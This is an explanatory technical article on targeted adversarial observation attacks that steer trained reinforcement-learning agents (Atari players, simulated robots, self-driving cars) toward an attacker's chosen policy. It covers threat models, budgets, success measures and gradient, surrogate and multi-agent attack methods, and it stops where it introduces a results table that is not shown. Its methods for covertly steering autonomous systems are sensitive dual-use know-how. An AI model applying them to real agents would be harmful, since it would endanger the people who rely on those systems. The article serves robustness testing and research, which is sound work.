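# Targeted observation attacks that make a reinforcement learning agent follow another policy

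## Agents, observations and targeted attacks

A targeted observation attack slightly alters what a trained reinforcement learning agent observes, so that the agent takes actions an attacker has chosen. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. The trained agent might play a video game, move a robot arm or drive a car. An attacker who alters its camera image or sensor readings step after step can sometimes make it behave like a quite different agent. The agent under attack is called the victim, and the rule for choosing actions that the attacker wants it to reproduce is called the target policy. Research on such attacks dates from 2017, and most of it concerns Atari games and simulated robots.

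### How an agent chooses an action

The usual mathematical model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, defines an MDP by a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R, a transition function P and a distribution of starting states. At time step t, the environment is in state s_t and the agent takes action a_t. The function P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) gives the probability of each next state, and R gives the reward r_t. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

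A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of one that arrives immediately. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π, and the action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows π. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. After training, the reward no longer affects the agent's choices. The trained policy is a fixed function, nearly always a neural network, that maps inputs to actions, and the attacker targets this function.

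When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as joystick moves, its network has one output for each action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It has between 4 and 18 outputs, depending on the game. Each output estimates the Q-value of one action, and the agent takes the action with the largest estimate. Other agents turn the outputs, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "left", "right" and "fire" give probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. To make a DQN with the same three outputs go right, an attacker has to make the output for "right" the largest.

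When an agent controls a robot's joints, its network outputs real numbers, for instance one torque per joint, instead of choosing from a list of actions. In the common Gaussian design, the network computes an average action μ(s), and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. An attacked robot can therefore come close to the attacker's chosen action without matching it exactly, so anyone who tests such an agent has to decide how close an action must be for the attack to count as successful.

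### State, observation and network input

In the definitions above, the policy takes as input the state, which is a complete description of the environment. Real agents seldom have access to the state and instead act on an observation, the part of it that reaches them. For example, the Atari agents of Mnih and colleagues cannot access the emulator's internal state and receive only the screen, a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels.

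The agent's software converts each frame of the game to greyscale, shrinks and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels, and joins the last four into one block of 28,224 numbers, which is the network's input. A single frame from Pong shows where the ball is but not its speed or direction, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for stacking several frames. Because the agent commonly acts only on every fourth frame of the game, the four stacked frames span 16 emulator frames, according to *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). This is roughly a quarter of a second of play.

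Papers on attacks use these words loosely, and the looseness can hide how much power an attacker has. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, call the four-frame block the agent's "state". OpenAI warns that the standard notation often writes s where an o for observation would be correct. "Perturbing the state" can thus mean any of the following in an Atari game:

- moving the ball in the emulator, which changes the true state;
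- altering the newest picture on its way to the agent, which changes the observation;
- altering all four pictures in the block, which changes the network's input and rewrites the agent's memory of the three earlier frames.

Hussenot and colleagues consider the last of these too strong an assumption for realistic settings, since the attacker would need to modify the agent's internals. An attacker who can change only the newest picture controls a quarter of the network's input at that moment.

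An observation perturbation, strictly defined, is a bounded change to what the victim observes that leaves the true state unchanged. The bound, ε, is the attacker's budget, usually the largest change allowed to any single value. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that, as a result, a perturbation at one step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. For example, changing where the ball appears to be affects the game only if it makes the agent move the paddle differently.

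### From a wrong answer to a chosen behaviour

The technique comes from image recognition. Given a classifier C and an image x, an adversarial example is an image x′ that differs from x by at most ε but receives a different label, C(x′) ≠ C(x). Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, note that classifiers misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with much larger random noise. A policy that picks from a list of actions has the same form as a classifier, with actions in place of labels, so the same methods apply to it.

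An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim takes any action other than its normal one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim takes the action the attacker chose. Suppose a Pong agent would normally move its paddle up, but could also move it down or hold it still. An untargeted attack succeeds if the agent does either of the other two, but a targeted attack meant to hold the paddle still fails if the paddle moves down.

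Attacks also differ in the attacker's aim over a whole episode. In a reward-minimisation attack, the attacker tries to make the victim's total reward as low as possible, while in a behaviour-targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the victim act as the target policy would, regardless of the effect on reward.

Causing a wrong action at every step does not guarantee the lowest reward. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) show this with a small grid in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best and worst routes both pass through one square, and both leave it to the right. An attacker who forces a wrong action there pushes the victim off the worst route as well as the best one. Their attack first trains a policy that earns as little as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. They call this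 attack targeted, which accurately describes the method, but the aim is still to minimise reward. Making the victim follow a target policy and minimising its reward coincide when the target policy is the worst one available.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) illustrates the difference between reward-minimisation and behaviour-targeted attacks with a self-driving car. The car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and safely, and receives a large penalty for an accident. A reward-minimisation attack would try to cause the accident. A behaviour-targeted attack might slow the car at one crossing so that traffic backs up there, or steer it towards a shop whose trade benefits the attacker. Slowing the car reduces its reward somewhat, but steering it past the shop need not. If two routes are equally fast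 and safe, the car earns its usual return on the one that passes the shop, so someone monitoring only the reward would not notice the attack.

A targeted attack can even raise the victim's reward. Hussenot and colleagues steered Atari agents trained with DQN towards the policy of an agent trained with Rainbow, a later algorithm that scored higher on the chosen games. With a large enough budget, the attacked agents reached Rainbow's score. The researchers used the score as a rough sign that the victim's behaviour had come to match the target's, and were not trying to improve DQN.

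### The first attacks, and two different problems

Two papers from early 2017 opened the subject, and they attacked agents at different stages. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies that were already trained, using four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms. They perturbed the whole four-frame input to push each policy away from its preferred action. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. Another version of the attack concentrated the changes on a few pixels. In Pong, it added a false ball below the real one, and the paddle missed. Perturbations computed on one policy also harmed others trained for the same game, though less. All of these attacks were untargeted, and the experiments measured how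 far the score fell regardless of which wrong action the victim took.

A change of 0.001 is smaller than one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.004 on the same scale, so the altered picture rounds back to the original in 8-bit form. Huang and colleagues mention this to show that no viewer could see the change. It also means that the attacker has to make the change after the image is last stored in 8-bit form, which in practice means working inside the agent's own software.

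Behzadan and Munir attacked a DQN while it was still learning to play Pong. The attacker could alter pixels but not the score, and aimed to make the DQN learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. To get this target policy, the attacker first trains a separate DQN with the sign of the score reversed, so that it learns to lose. The attacker also trains a replica of the learner's network, starting from random weights and using the same observations. For each new screen, the attacker finds the target policy's action, computes a perturbation that makes the replica rate that action highest, and passes the altered screen to the learner. DQN training moves each Q-value towards the reward just received plus the discounted highest Q-value on the next screen. Altered screens therefore distort the Q-values the learner trains towards, and it should gradually come to rate the attacker's actions highest.

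Parts of the attack were tested separately on 100 sampled observations. One of the two perturbation methods always made the network choose a randomly selected target action instead of its best one, and more than 70% of the perturbations also worked on a second network. In the full experiment, the attacked learner's score soon fell below an unattacked learner's and stayed there.

That result is weaker than the name "policy induction" suggests. The learner may have lost because it acquired the losing policy or because it learned nothing useful, and Behzadan and Munir did not report how often its actions matched the target policy's. The perturbations also continued throughout, so the score may have fallen because the learner's weights were corrupted or because the attacker was deceiving it at each move. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), a follow-up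 that presents the attack as its authors' own earlier work, describes it as manipulation "at training time" and again measures its effect by reward, which departed from the normal course after 12 epochs.

Steering a learner has since become a separate line of research, often using methods other than false observations. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), for example, the attacker tampers with the rewards during training. One target policy makes the HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, run backwards.

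This kind of attack changes the agent's weights, so if it succeeds, the agent keeps following the attacker's policy after the attack ends. It is difficult because the attacker has to predict how a learning algorithm will respond to a long series of corrupted examples.

An attack on a trained agent does not change its weights. The attacker has to alter the observation at every step where the victim would otherwise take a different action from the one the attacker wants, and fast enough to keep up with the game or the car. When the alterations stop, the victim goes back to following its own policy from whatever state it has reached. Because the victim is no longer learning, the attacker faces a fixed function and needs an input, within the budget, for which that function returns the chosen action. Such an input may not exist. For these reasons, methods for attacking trained agents and methods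 for poisoning training rarely shed much light on each other's problem, and Yamabe and colleagues, who assume a victim with a fixed policy, place training-time poisoning outside their threat model.

A recent study of attacks on robot controllers, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), sets out one step of an attack on a trained agent in three expressions:

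- õ_t = o_t + δ_t, where no entry of δ_t is larger than ε in size;
- a_t = π(õ_t);
- s_{t+1} ~ P(· | s_t, a_t).

The attacker adds a perturbation δ_t to the observation, and the victim's unchanged policy π acts on the result. The environment's next state depends on the true state s_t and the victim's action a_t, so the attacker can influence the environment only by changing a_t.

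## Setting up a test: access, budget, target and measure

Before computing any perturbation, a tester has to decide what the attacker can see and change, how large a change may be, which behaviour is the target, and how to score the result. The same agent can look secure under one set of choices and easy to steer under another.

### Access

A white-box attacker knows the victim's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each input value to make a chosen action more likely. Normally only an agent's developers have this access. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) treats this as an advantage for whoever is looking for flaws. If the weights are public, attackers have the same access.

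An attack that uses the victim's weights can be weaker than one that doesn't. Yamabe and colleagues attacked a simulated robot arm that had learned to open a window, aiming to make it close the window instead. A gradient attack, which used the weights but treated each time step separately, made the arm close the window in 8% of episodes. An attack learned over whole episodes succeeded in 74%, though it saw only the victim's inputs. Access to the weights mattered much more in a small simulated maze that the victim saw as an image. The victim's average return was 0.37 without attack, and the target policy's was 0.96. A learned attack that used the weights raised the victim's return to 0.92, while attacks without them reached 0.50 at most. A tester who has the weights therefore learns most by running both gradient and learned attacks.

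A black-box attacker sees the victim's inputs and actions, and a no-box attacker sees only its inputs. Both levels of access resemble that of an outsider who has tapped a camera feed. If such an attack fails, the agent may be resistant or the attack method may be weak.

These labels also leave out several things an attacker may need. The no-box attacker of Yamabe and colleagues never sees an action, but it trains by feeding false observations to the running victim and watching what happens next. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* counts this as querying the victim, and describes an attack that needs only 20 recorded episodes and a matching copy of the task environment. Even a copy may be hard to get. A common black-box method trains a substitute agent on the victim's task and attacks the substitute. *Snooping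 Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers this method rather unrealistic because it needs unlimited use of the environment. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) rules out access to the training environment. The clearest reports give numbers as well as a label. *SEBA* (2025), a black-box attack on agents that see images, separately counts environment steps, victim queries during training and victim queries at each step of the attack.

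An attacker's ability to change what the agent sees is separate from the attacker's knowledge of the agent. Hussenot and colleagues use "read-only" for an attacker who may inspect the agent's internals, including its weights, but can alter only the newest observation. This setting suits a test of a compromised camera or cable. An attacker with write access can also alter the frames the agent has stored, which suits a test of what happens if someone compromises the agent's own software. The two settings are equivalent for an agent that acts on a single observation and stores nothing.

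A read-only attacker still affects the agent's memory, but more slowly. In an Atari agent, an altered frame stays in the four-frame block for the next three decisions. From the fourth step of a continuous attack, every frame in the block carries a perturbation, and the three older perturbations were meant to produce earlier actions. A perturbation that works on a block with three clean frames may fail on this mixture. Hussenot and colleagues therefore put randomly chosen perturbations on the three older frames before testing each candidate on the newest, when selecting perturbations for a black-box version of their attack.

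### Budget

A tester states the budget in terms of a norm, a rule that turns the N changes in a perturbation δ into one number. Two are common:

- L∞ norm: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|;
- L2 norm: the square root of the summed squares, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²).

The usual budget is an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each value. An L2 limit instead caps the total size of the change, which the attacker can spread thinly or concentrate on a few values. Perturbations with the same L∞ limit can have different L2 norms. If all N values change by exactly ε, the L2 norm is ε√N. For one 84 × 84 frame √N is 84, so ε = 0.03 gives an L2 norm of 2.52. One perturbation that Hussenot and colleagues computed for Space Invaders, also with a limit of 0.03, had an L2 norm of only 0.78.

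The units of ε matter as much as the norm. On images, ε is usually a fraction of the brightness range, so 0.03 is about 8 of 255 grey levels. For robots, researchers often standardise each reading by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Yamabe and colleagues use ε = 0.3 on such readings, which is 0.3 standard deviations. This lets the attacker shift a robot hand's recorded position by 3 cm if its standard deviation is 10 cm, but allows only a tiny change to the speed of a joint that hardly varies. On an image, 0.3 would be about 76 grey levels, and Yamabe and colleagues reduce the budget to 3 grey levels for their image experiments.

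*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* sets its limits, ε, in the sensors' original units, before any standardisation. They range from 0.01 to 0.20 on one family of simulated robots and from 0.003 to 0.007 on a driving task. Readers can't tell from these ranges which task gave the attacker more freedom. Equal values of ε from different studies are comparable only if the inputs and their scaling are the same.

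Some tests let the attacker make a large change to a small area. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) attacks robots that see through cameras, and allows changes of up to 64 grey levels within a fixed square covering a quarter of each image. It does not alter the robot's own position readings. A limit on area suits an attacker who can cover part of the view, while a small limit on every pixel is better for testing changes that a human viewer would miss.

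Schott and colleagues describe two ways of using a budget. A tester can fix ε and look for the perturbation with the greatest effect, or look for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. Searching for the smallest shows how close a single decision is to changing. A fixed limit is easier to apply to a whole episode, but the result depends on the limit the tester picked, so it helps to test several. Yamabe and colleagues used six, from 0.05 to 0.5. On the window-closing task and a similar one with a drawer, episodes at small budgets either succeeded completely or failed completely, so the average return at those budgets describes hardly any actual episode. The researchers suspect that the starting position determined which episodes succeeded.

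### Target

A tester can specify the target behaviour in at least five ways.

| Target given as | What the attacker must supply | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | A policy that is good at the target behaviour | Which of its actions matter |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of the behaviour | What to do in situations outside the recordings |
| Reward function | A formula that scores each step | How the victim earns the reward |
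| Human preferences | Many judgements between pairs of short clips | Whatever the clips did not cover |
| End state | A condition to check, such as a location | The route and the timing |

A trained policy specifies the target most fully, because it gives an action for any input and lets the tester check the victim at every step. However, a well-designed target policy can be hard to supply, and *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for learning one from human preferences instead.

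A policy's actions may be useless in situations it never trained on. Yin and colleagues tried to match a target policy that they made by moving the goal in the scene and recording the victim's own response. The victim almost never reached moved goals, so its responses were a poor guide, and the method produced no usable perturbation on any of four tasks. The researchers also blame errors that accumulate during a run. Separating the two causes would require a target policy that can reach the moved goals. They switched to computing one perturbation for each direction of movement, and a human operator, in place of a target policy, chose among them to bring the robot to an end point.

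Demonstrations need less preparation, since the attacker only has to record the desired behaviour a few times. Yamabe and colleagues normally used 20 episodes. Performance was only slightly worse with four, but it fell with one, which they attributed to the variety of starting positions. With a reward function, the attacker doesn't have to perform the behaviour, but someone has to write the function. In the robot-arm tasks of Yamabe and colleagues, reversing the sign of the reward for closing a window does not give the reward for opening it.

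Human preferences are useful for specifying a target behaviour that is easier to recognise than to define. Bai and colleagues used between 1,000 and 9,000 judgements per task, but a program that always judged correctly provided them instead of people. People make mistakes, so an attacker who relies on them might need more judgements.

An end state is the least demanding target and the easiest to check. It is enough if the attacker wants a car to arrive at a particular shop, but not if the car must also slow down at one crossing on the way.

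### Measures and controls

The action-match rate is the share of time steps at which the attacked victim takes the target policy's action. It needs a baseline, because the two policies may often agree without any attack. If they agree on 60% of steps without an attack and 70% under attack, the attack has closed a quarter of the 40-point gap to full agreement. Hussenot and colleagues measure the baseline in episodes without an attack. However, an attacked victim reaches different situations, where the natural agreement may be higher or lower. A tester who can query the victim should therefore also record what it would have done with the clean observation at each step of the attacked episode.

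For robots, *SEBA* counts a success when one component of the action, which can range from −1 to 1, falls inside a chosen interval. If the interval is 0.5 wide, an agent that picked values uniformly at random would succeed a quarter of the time. The other components can take any value, so an attack could count as a success even if a robot arm moved sideways as the attacker intended but also dropped what it was holding.

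A high match rate does not guarantee the target behaviour. In one of the Atari experiments, a rate of 85% was not enough to reach the target policy's score. A lower rate can work if someone corrects the errors as they happen. In a simulated indoor navigation task, Yin and colleagues' perturbations pushed the robot in the intended direction only 66 to 70% of the time, but their operators still steered it to every chosen end point.

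Return on the target task measures the outcome of a whole episode, but it can include credit for partial progress. Yamabe and colleagues tried to make a robot arm open a tap it had been trained to close. Their gradient attack earned a return of about 2,500, more than half of the target policy's 4,500, without opening the tap in any of 50 episodes. Measuring task success would have shown this failure, but that measure treats a near miss the same as no movement at all, and it depends on a threshold. In one set of tests, for example, Bai and colleagues count an attack as successful if the object ends within 5 cm of its goal.

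Episode length can distort totals as well. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* measures safety violations, and an attack that crashes the robot early can produce a lower total than a milder attack that leaves it running. The paper therefore reports violations per step and how often episodes end early. Return on a target task needs the same precaution, since a robot may follow the target policy closely for a hundred steps and then fall.

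A random-noise control shows how much of an attack's effect comes from disturbing the victim's observations in any way. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws each change uniformly from between −ε and ε and clips the result to valid values. This control is fairly weak because its typical (root-mean-square) change is about 0.58ε, while many gradient attacks change every value by the full ε. Changing each value by either +ε or −ε at random makes a fairer comparison, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* lists both this noise and uniform noise.

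Control results from one study do not carry over to another. Yamabe and colleagues found that random noise succeeded in 22% of episodes when the target was closing a drawer. Bai and colleagues, who trained their victim agents with a different algorithm, found that it succeeded in none for the same target.

A normalised score puts the attack between the control and the target policy:

score = (attack return − random-noise return) / (target return − random-noise return)

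If the return is 1,000 for noise, 4,000 for the target policy and 3,400 for the attacked victim, the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means the attack did no better than noise, and 1 means the victim got as much return as the target policy. The score has all the faults of return, including credit for partial progress. It can also exceed 1, in which case the victim got more return than the target policy and so cannot have been copying it exactly.

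The formula is unreliable when the target policy barely beats noise, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the target does worse than noise, the denominator becomes negative. One of the weaker target policies that Yamabe and colleagues tried on the window-closing task earned 803, while noise earned 947. Their attack earned 777, less than either, and would score about 1.2. Publishing the returns next to the score lets a reader catch such cases.

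### Targets that share the victim's task

A target policy that solves the victim's own task makes a weak test, because the victim already does much of what the target policy does. Any attack that happens to improve the victim's performance will also look like successful steering.

Yamabe and colleagues ran one set of experiments on simulated walking and running robots. They stopped the victims' training early, so that they performed only moderately well, and used a better policy for the same task as the target. Without an attack, the victims earned 66%, 59% and 40% of the target policy's return on the three robots. On the first two robots, an attack that maximised reward without trying to copy the target policy earned more than that policy did. A high return there means that the attacker made the robot run faster, but the robot may not be running the way the target policy does.

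The normalised score makes this problem worse, because noise usually harms an agent on its own task. Suppose a victim's return is 3,000 undisturbed and 1,000 under noise, and the target policy's return is 4,500. An attack that changes nothing then scores 0.57. For such targets, the victim's undisturbed return is a better zero point than its return under noise.

The main Atari experiments of Hussenot and colleagues have this weakness too, since victim and target had both learned to score well in the same game. As a check, the researchers attacked victims with random, untrained weights, which shared no skill with the target. The attack worked, but so did a simple gradient attack that had failed to reproduce the target's score with trained victims. Untrained networks were therefore easier to fool, and the check does not show how well the attack would work on a trained victim whose own task conflicts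 with the target's.

Opposite tasks, such as making a robot arm open a drawer when it was trained to close one, test this directly. The victim must do something its training discouraged, and partial agreement between the two policies contributes less to success. None of the attacks Yamabe and colleagues tested opened the drawer in any of 50 episodes. Bai and colleagues report 85.5% success on a task of the same name, but their victims were trained differently and their attack uses the victim's weights.

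## Forcing one chosen action

At each time step, the attacker starts from the current observation o and an action a* that the victim should take, usually the one the target policy would choose. The attacker then looks for a perturbation δ that solves this problem:

maximise log π(a* | o + δ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in size.

Taking the logarithm does not change which perturbation is best, but it gives a useful gradient even when a* is initially very unlikely. A DQN always takes the action with the largest Q-value, and a tiny change to the input almost never changes which value is largest, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities when computing perturbations, while the victim still took the action with the largest Q-value.

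Attackers usually solve the problem with one of three methods from image recognition. All three follow gradients, and the more thorough ones take longer at each time step.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget. Huang and colleagues used it for their untargeted attacks. The targeted version moves towards a*:

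δ = ε · sign(∇ₒ log π(a* | o)).

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per time step. On images, the attacker also clips the result to the valid brightness range.

As an example, take a victim that reads two numbers, o₁ and o₂, and computes three logits:

- left: 2.0 + o₁
- stay: 1.8 + o₂
- right: 0.5 − o₁ − o₂

Both readings are 0, so the victim's most likely action is left. The attacker wants it to go right. The gradient of log π(right | o) is the weights for "right", (−1, −1), minus the average of all three actions' weights, with each action counted in proportion to its probability. The probabilities are 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, so the average is (0.38, 0.29) and the gradient is (−1.38, −1.29). Both components are negative, so FGSM lowers both readings by ε.

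| Perturbation | Left | Stay | Right | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| (−0.6, −0.6) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.43 |

A step of 0.3 fails because "right" still has the smallest logit. A step of 0.6 succeeds if the victim always takes the action with the largest logit. If the victim samples its actions instead, it still takes an action other than "right" 57% of the time, so the tester has to know how the victim chooses actions before counting a success.

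No other perturbation within 0.3 would have worked either, since "right" cannot rise above 1.1 and "left" cannot fall below 1.7. FGSM finds the best perturbation here because each logit changes at a constant rate. In a neural network the rates change as the input changes, and FGSM uses only the rates at the starting point. Suppose the target action's logit is 0.1 below the best alternative. Raising one reading by 0.2 puts the target 0.1 ahead, but raising it further makes the target fall behind again. With a budget of 0.6, FGSM raises the reading by the full 0.6 and the attack fails. Huang and colleagues used FGSM because it is fast, and accepted a somewhat lower success rate.

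FGSM also has versions for other norms. With an L2 limit, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient instead of its sign. With a limit on the sum of all the changes (the L1 norm), the attacker changes the values with the largest gradients by a total of εN, where N is the number of inputs. For an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, this total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. This is how such a small ε could produce the false ball in Pong.

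### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α. It recomputes the gradient each time and cuts the perturbation back whenever it leaves the budget:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₒ log π(a* | o + δ)), −ε, ε).

In the case where FGSM jumped too far, PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches the best value after four steps and then hovers around it. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so PGD with 30 steps takes about 30 times as long as FGSM. PGD typically fails by getting stuck at a point where every small change makes a* less likely, although a better point exists elsewhere within the budget. Restarting from several random points reduces this risk but multiplies the running time.

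Yamabe and colleagues used 30 steps of size ε/30, starting from a small random perturbation. With their usual budget of 0.3, each step was 0.01. This setting is cautious because 30 steps only just cover the distance from the centre of the budget to its edge, so any input value whose gradient changes sign on the way stops short of the limit. Larger steps would let the search reach the edge with steps left to reverse direction. A tester who gets a poor result from this setting should try larger steps before concluding that the victim is resistant.

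### The smallest change that works

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner devised the third method for image classifiers. Instead of doing as much as possible within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen output. In its common form, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(o + δ), where f = max(max_{a ≠ a*} Z(a) − Z(a*), 0).

Z(a) is the logit of action a on the perturbed observation. The function f measures how far Z(a*) is below the highest logit of any other action, and it is zero once Z(a*) reaches that logit. In the three-action example, f is 1.5 without a perturbation, 0.6 after the step of 0.3 and 0 after the step of 0.6. The constant c sets the weight of success relative to the size of the perturbation. If c is too small, the best solution leaves the victim's action unchanged, so the attacker usually tries several values. Each value needs a separate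 search, which often takes hundreds of gradient steps, so this is the slowest of the three methods.

In the example, the smallest solution lowers o₁ by 0.57 and o₂ by 0.37. Its L2 norm is 0.67, compared with 0.85 for lowering both by 0.6. All three logits equal 1.43 there, so the attacker has to change the observation slightly more, and can do so by building a safety margin into f.

The attack typically fails by finding a perturbation that forces the chosen action but exceeds the budget, because minimising the L2 norm does not minimise the largest single change. Suppose the L∞ limit is 0.55. The solution above changes o₁ by more than that, so the attacker has to discard it, even though lowering both readings by 0.55 would make the victim go right.

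The method's name does not guarantee that an attack on an agent was targeted. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) describes the method as minimising the distance to a given target action, but the constraint printed there requires only that some action other than the original have the largest Q-value. To force a chosen action a*, the constraint must require that a* have the largest Q-value on the perturbed observation.

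Korkmaz also found perturbations of less than one grey level in 255 that changed the preferred action of Atari agents trained to resist changes of that size. That training method had withstood PGD in its developers' tests. So a failed PGD attack is weak evidence that no effective perturbation exists, even when the attack is untargeted.

### Actions that are real numbers

A robot's action is a list of real numbers, and no logit has to overtake another. If the victim has a Gaussian policy with average action μ and standard deviation σ, then

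−log π(a* | o + δ) = ‖a* − μ(o + δ)‖² / 2σ² + a constant.

Making a* as likely as possible therefore means bringing the victim's average action as close as possible to a*. More generally, Yamabe and colleagues minimise

d(π(· | o + δ), π_tgt(· | o)),

where d is a measure of distance between the two policies' outputs. The victim receives the false observation and the target policy π_tgt receives the true one. Their PGD attack uses the squared distance between the two actions as d.

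*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same loss with a single step, adapting FGSM for the simulated HalfCheetah robot. The target is a random action near the victim's own, because the aim is to produce varied noise that affects the robot's decisions. An attacker who wants to control the robot would use the target policy's action instead.

A small distance does not always mean the attack succeeded, because squared distance weights errors in all components equally, though some components matter more to the task. If the attacker computes the loss from sampled actions, as the published listing of Yamabe and colleagues' PGD attack does, the victim's noise also adds σ² per component on average, even when the average action μ matches the target exactly. A tester should compute the final loss from μ where possible.

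Some recent robot controllers produce a whole block of future actions by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. *SteerTrace* (2026) attacks these controllers. Its loss is the squared error between the chosen action and the finished block, so the attacker has to pass the gradient back through every refinement step. With ten refinement steps, computing one gradient would take ten forward and ten backward passes through the action network. *SteerTrace* draws new starting noise at every iteration so that the perturbation does not depend on a single draw, and clips the perturbation to the budget after each update.

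Yin and colleagues tried to match a target policy on robots of this kind and failed, partly, they say, because of accumulated drift. Once the robot has left the reference path, the actions prepared for that path no longer suit it, and computing a new path during the run would take too long.

### When the weights are hidden

An attacker without the victim's weights cannot compute its gradient, but can train a surrogate network to copy the victim and use the surrogate's gradient instead. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected observations and the victim's Q-values for all actions. They converted both networks' Q-values to probabilities and trained the surrogate to reduce the difference between the two distributions. Then they computed FGSM perturbations on the surrogate and applied them to the victim's observations.

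In a driving simulator, this attack lowered the victim's reward more than perturbations taken from a separately trained agent did. This held whether or not the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. All of these attacks aimed to reduce reward, so the results do not show how often a surrogate can force a chosen action. The attacker also saw every action's Q-value, which is more than a black-box attacker normally sees. A record of actions alone shows which action the victim chose at each step but not how far below it the other actions' Q-values were, and a targeted attack depends on that difference.

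Xiao and colleagues also used finite differences to estimate gradients without a surrogate. The attacker raises one pixel slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the losses. Repeating this for every pixel of one 84 × 84 image takes 14,112 queries to the victim. To reduce this number, they tested a random sample of pixels first and then only the neighbours of pixels with large gradients, which works when such pixels lie close together. This took about 1,200 queries with 10 rounds of sampling and about 6,000 with 100. These counts are for a single gradient, and 30 PGD steps would need 30 gradients. The method also requires the victim's scores, since a tiny change to one pixel rarely changes the action itself.

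Later attacks need less from the victim. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* trains its surrogate on recordings of the task being performed, possibly by a different controller. At each control step, the attacker uses this surrogate and a learned model of the safety constraints to search for a perturbation, and sends only the final result to the victim. The surrogate may therefore perform the task well without closely copying the victim. This can be enough to cause a safety violation, but forcing one exact action requires a surrogate that responds to small observation changes as the victim does.

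*SEBA* replaces the victim's gradient with that of a separate critic, which estimates the victim's future reward from an altered image and an action. The attacker owns this critic and uses its gradients to train a generator network that produces each perturbation in one pass. Once the generator is trained, the attack makes no extra queries to the victim. The main experiments use the attack to minimise the victim's reward.

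### Choosing a harmful action in a team

A surrogate can also serve an attack on several cooperating agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, perturb only one agent at each time step. The attack, AdapAM, works as follows:

1. A selection policy reads the state of the whole environment and picks one agent.
2. A second part of this policy picks the action by that agent that should harm the team most.
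3. The attacker applies the Carlini-Wagner method to a surrogate of that agent and finds a false observation for which the surrogate takes the harmful action.
4. The real agent receives the false observation and acts on it.

The attacker trains the surrogates by imitation. For each agent, one network learns to reproduce the agent's actions while another learns to distinguish the imitated actions from real ones. The attacker trains the selection policy by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the team's reward. The attack as a whole therefore minimises the team's reward, but each perturbation targets one action.

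Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting because the attacker never sees the agents' networks. But the attacker still needs a lot more, including access to the full state of the environment and, according to their threat model, control over the chosen agent's actions during training.

They tested the attack in four StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. The table gives the share of games the team won in the battles and football scenarios when the attack ran at every step. For comparison, it also includes results for random noise on all agents' observations and for a method that directly controls one fixed agent.

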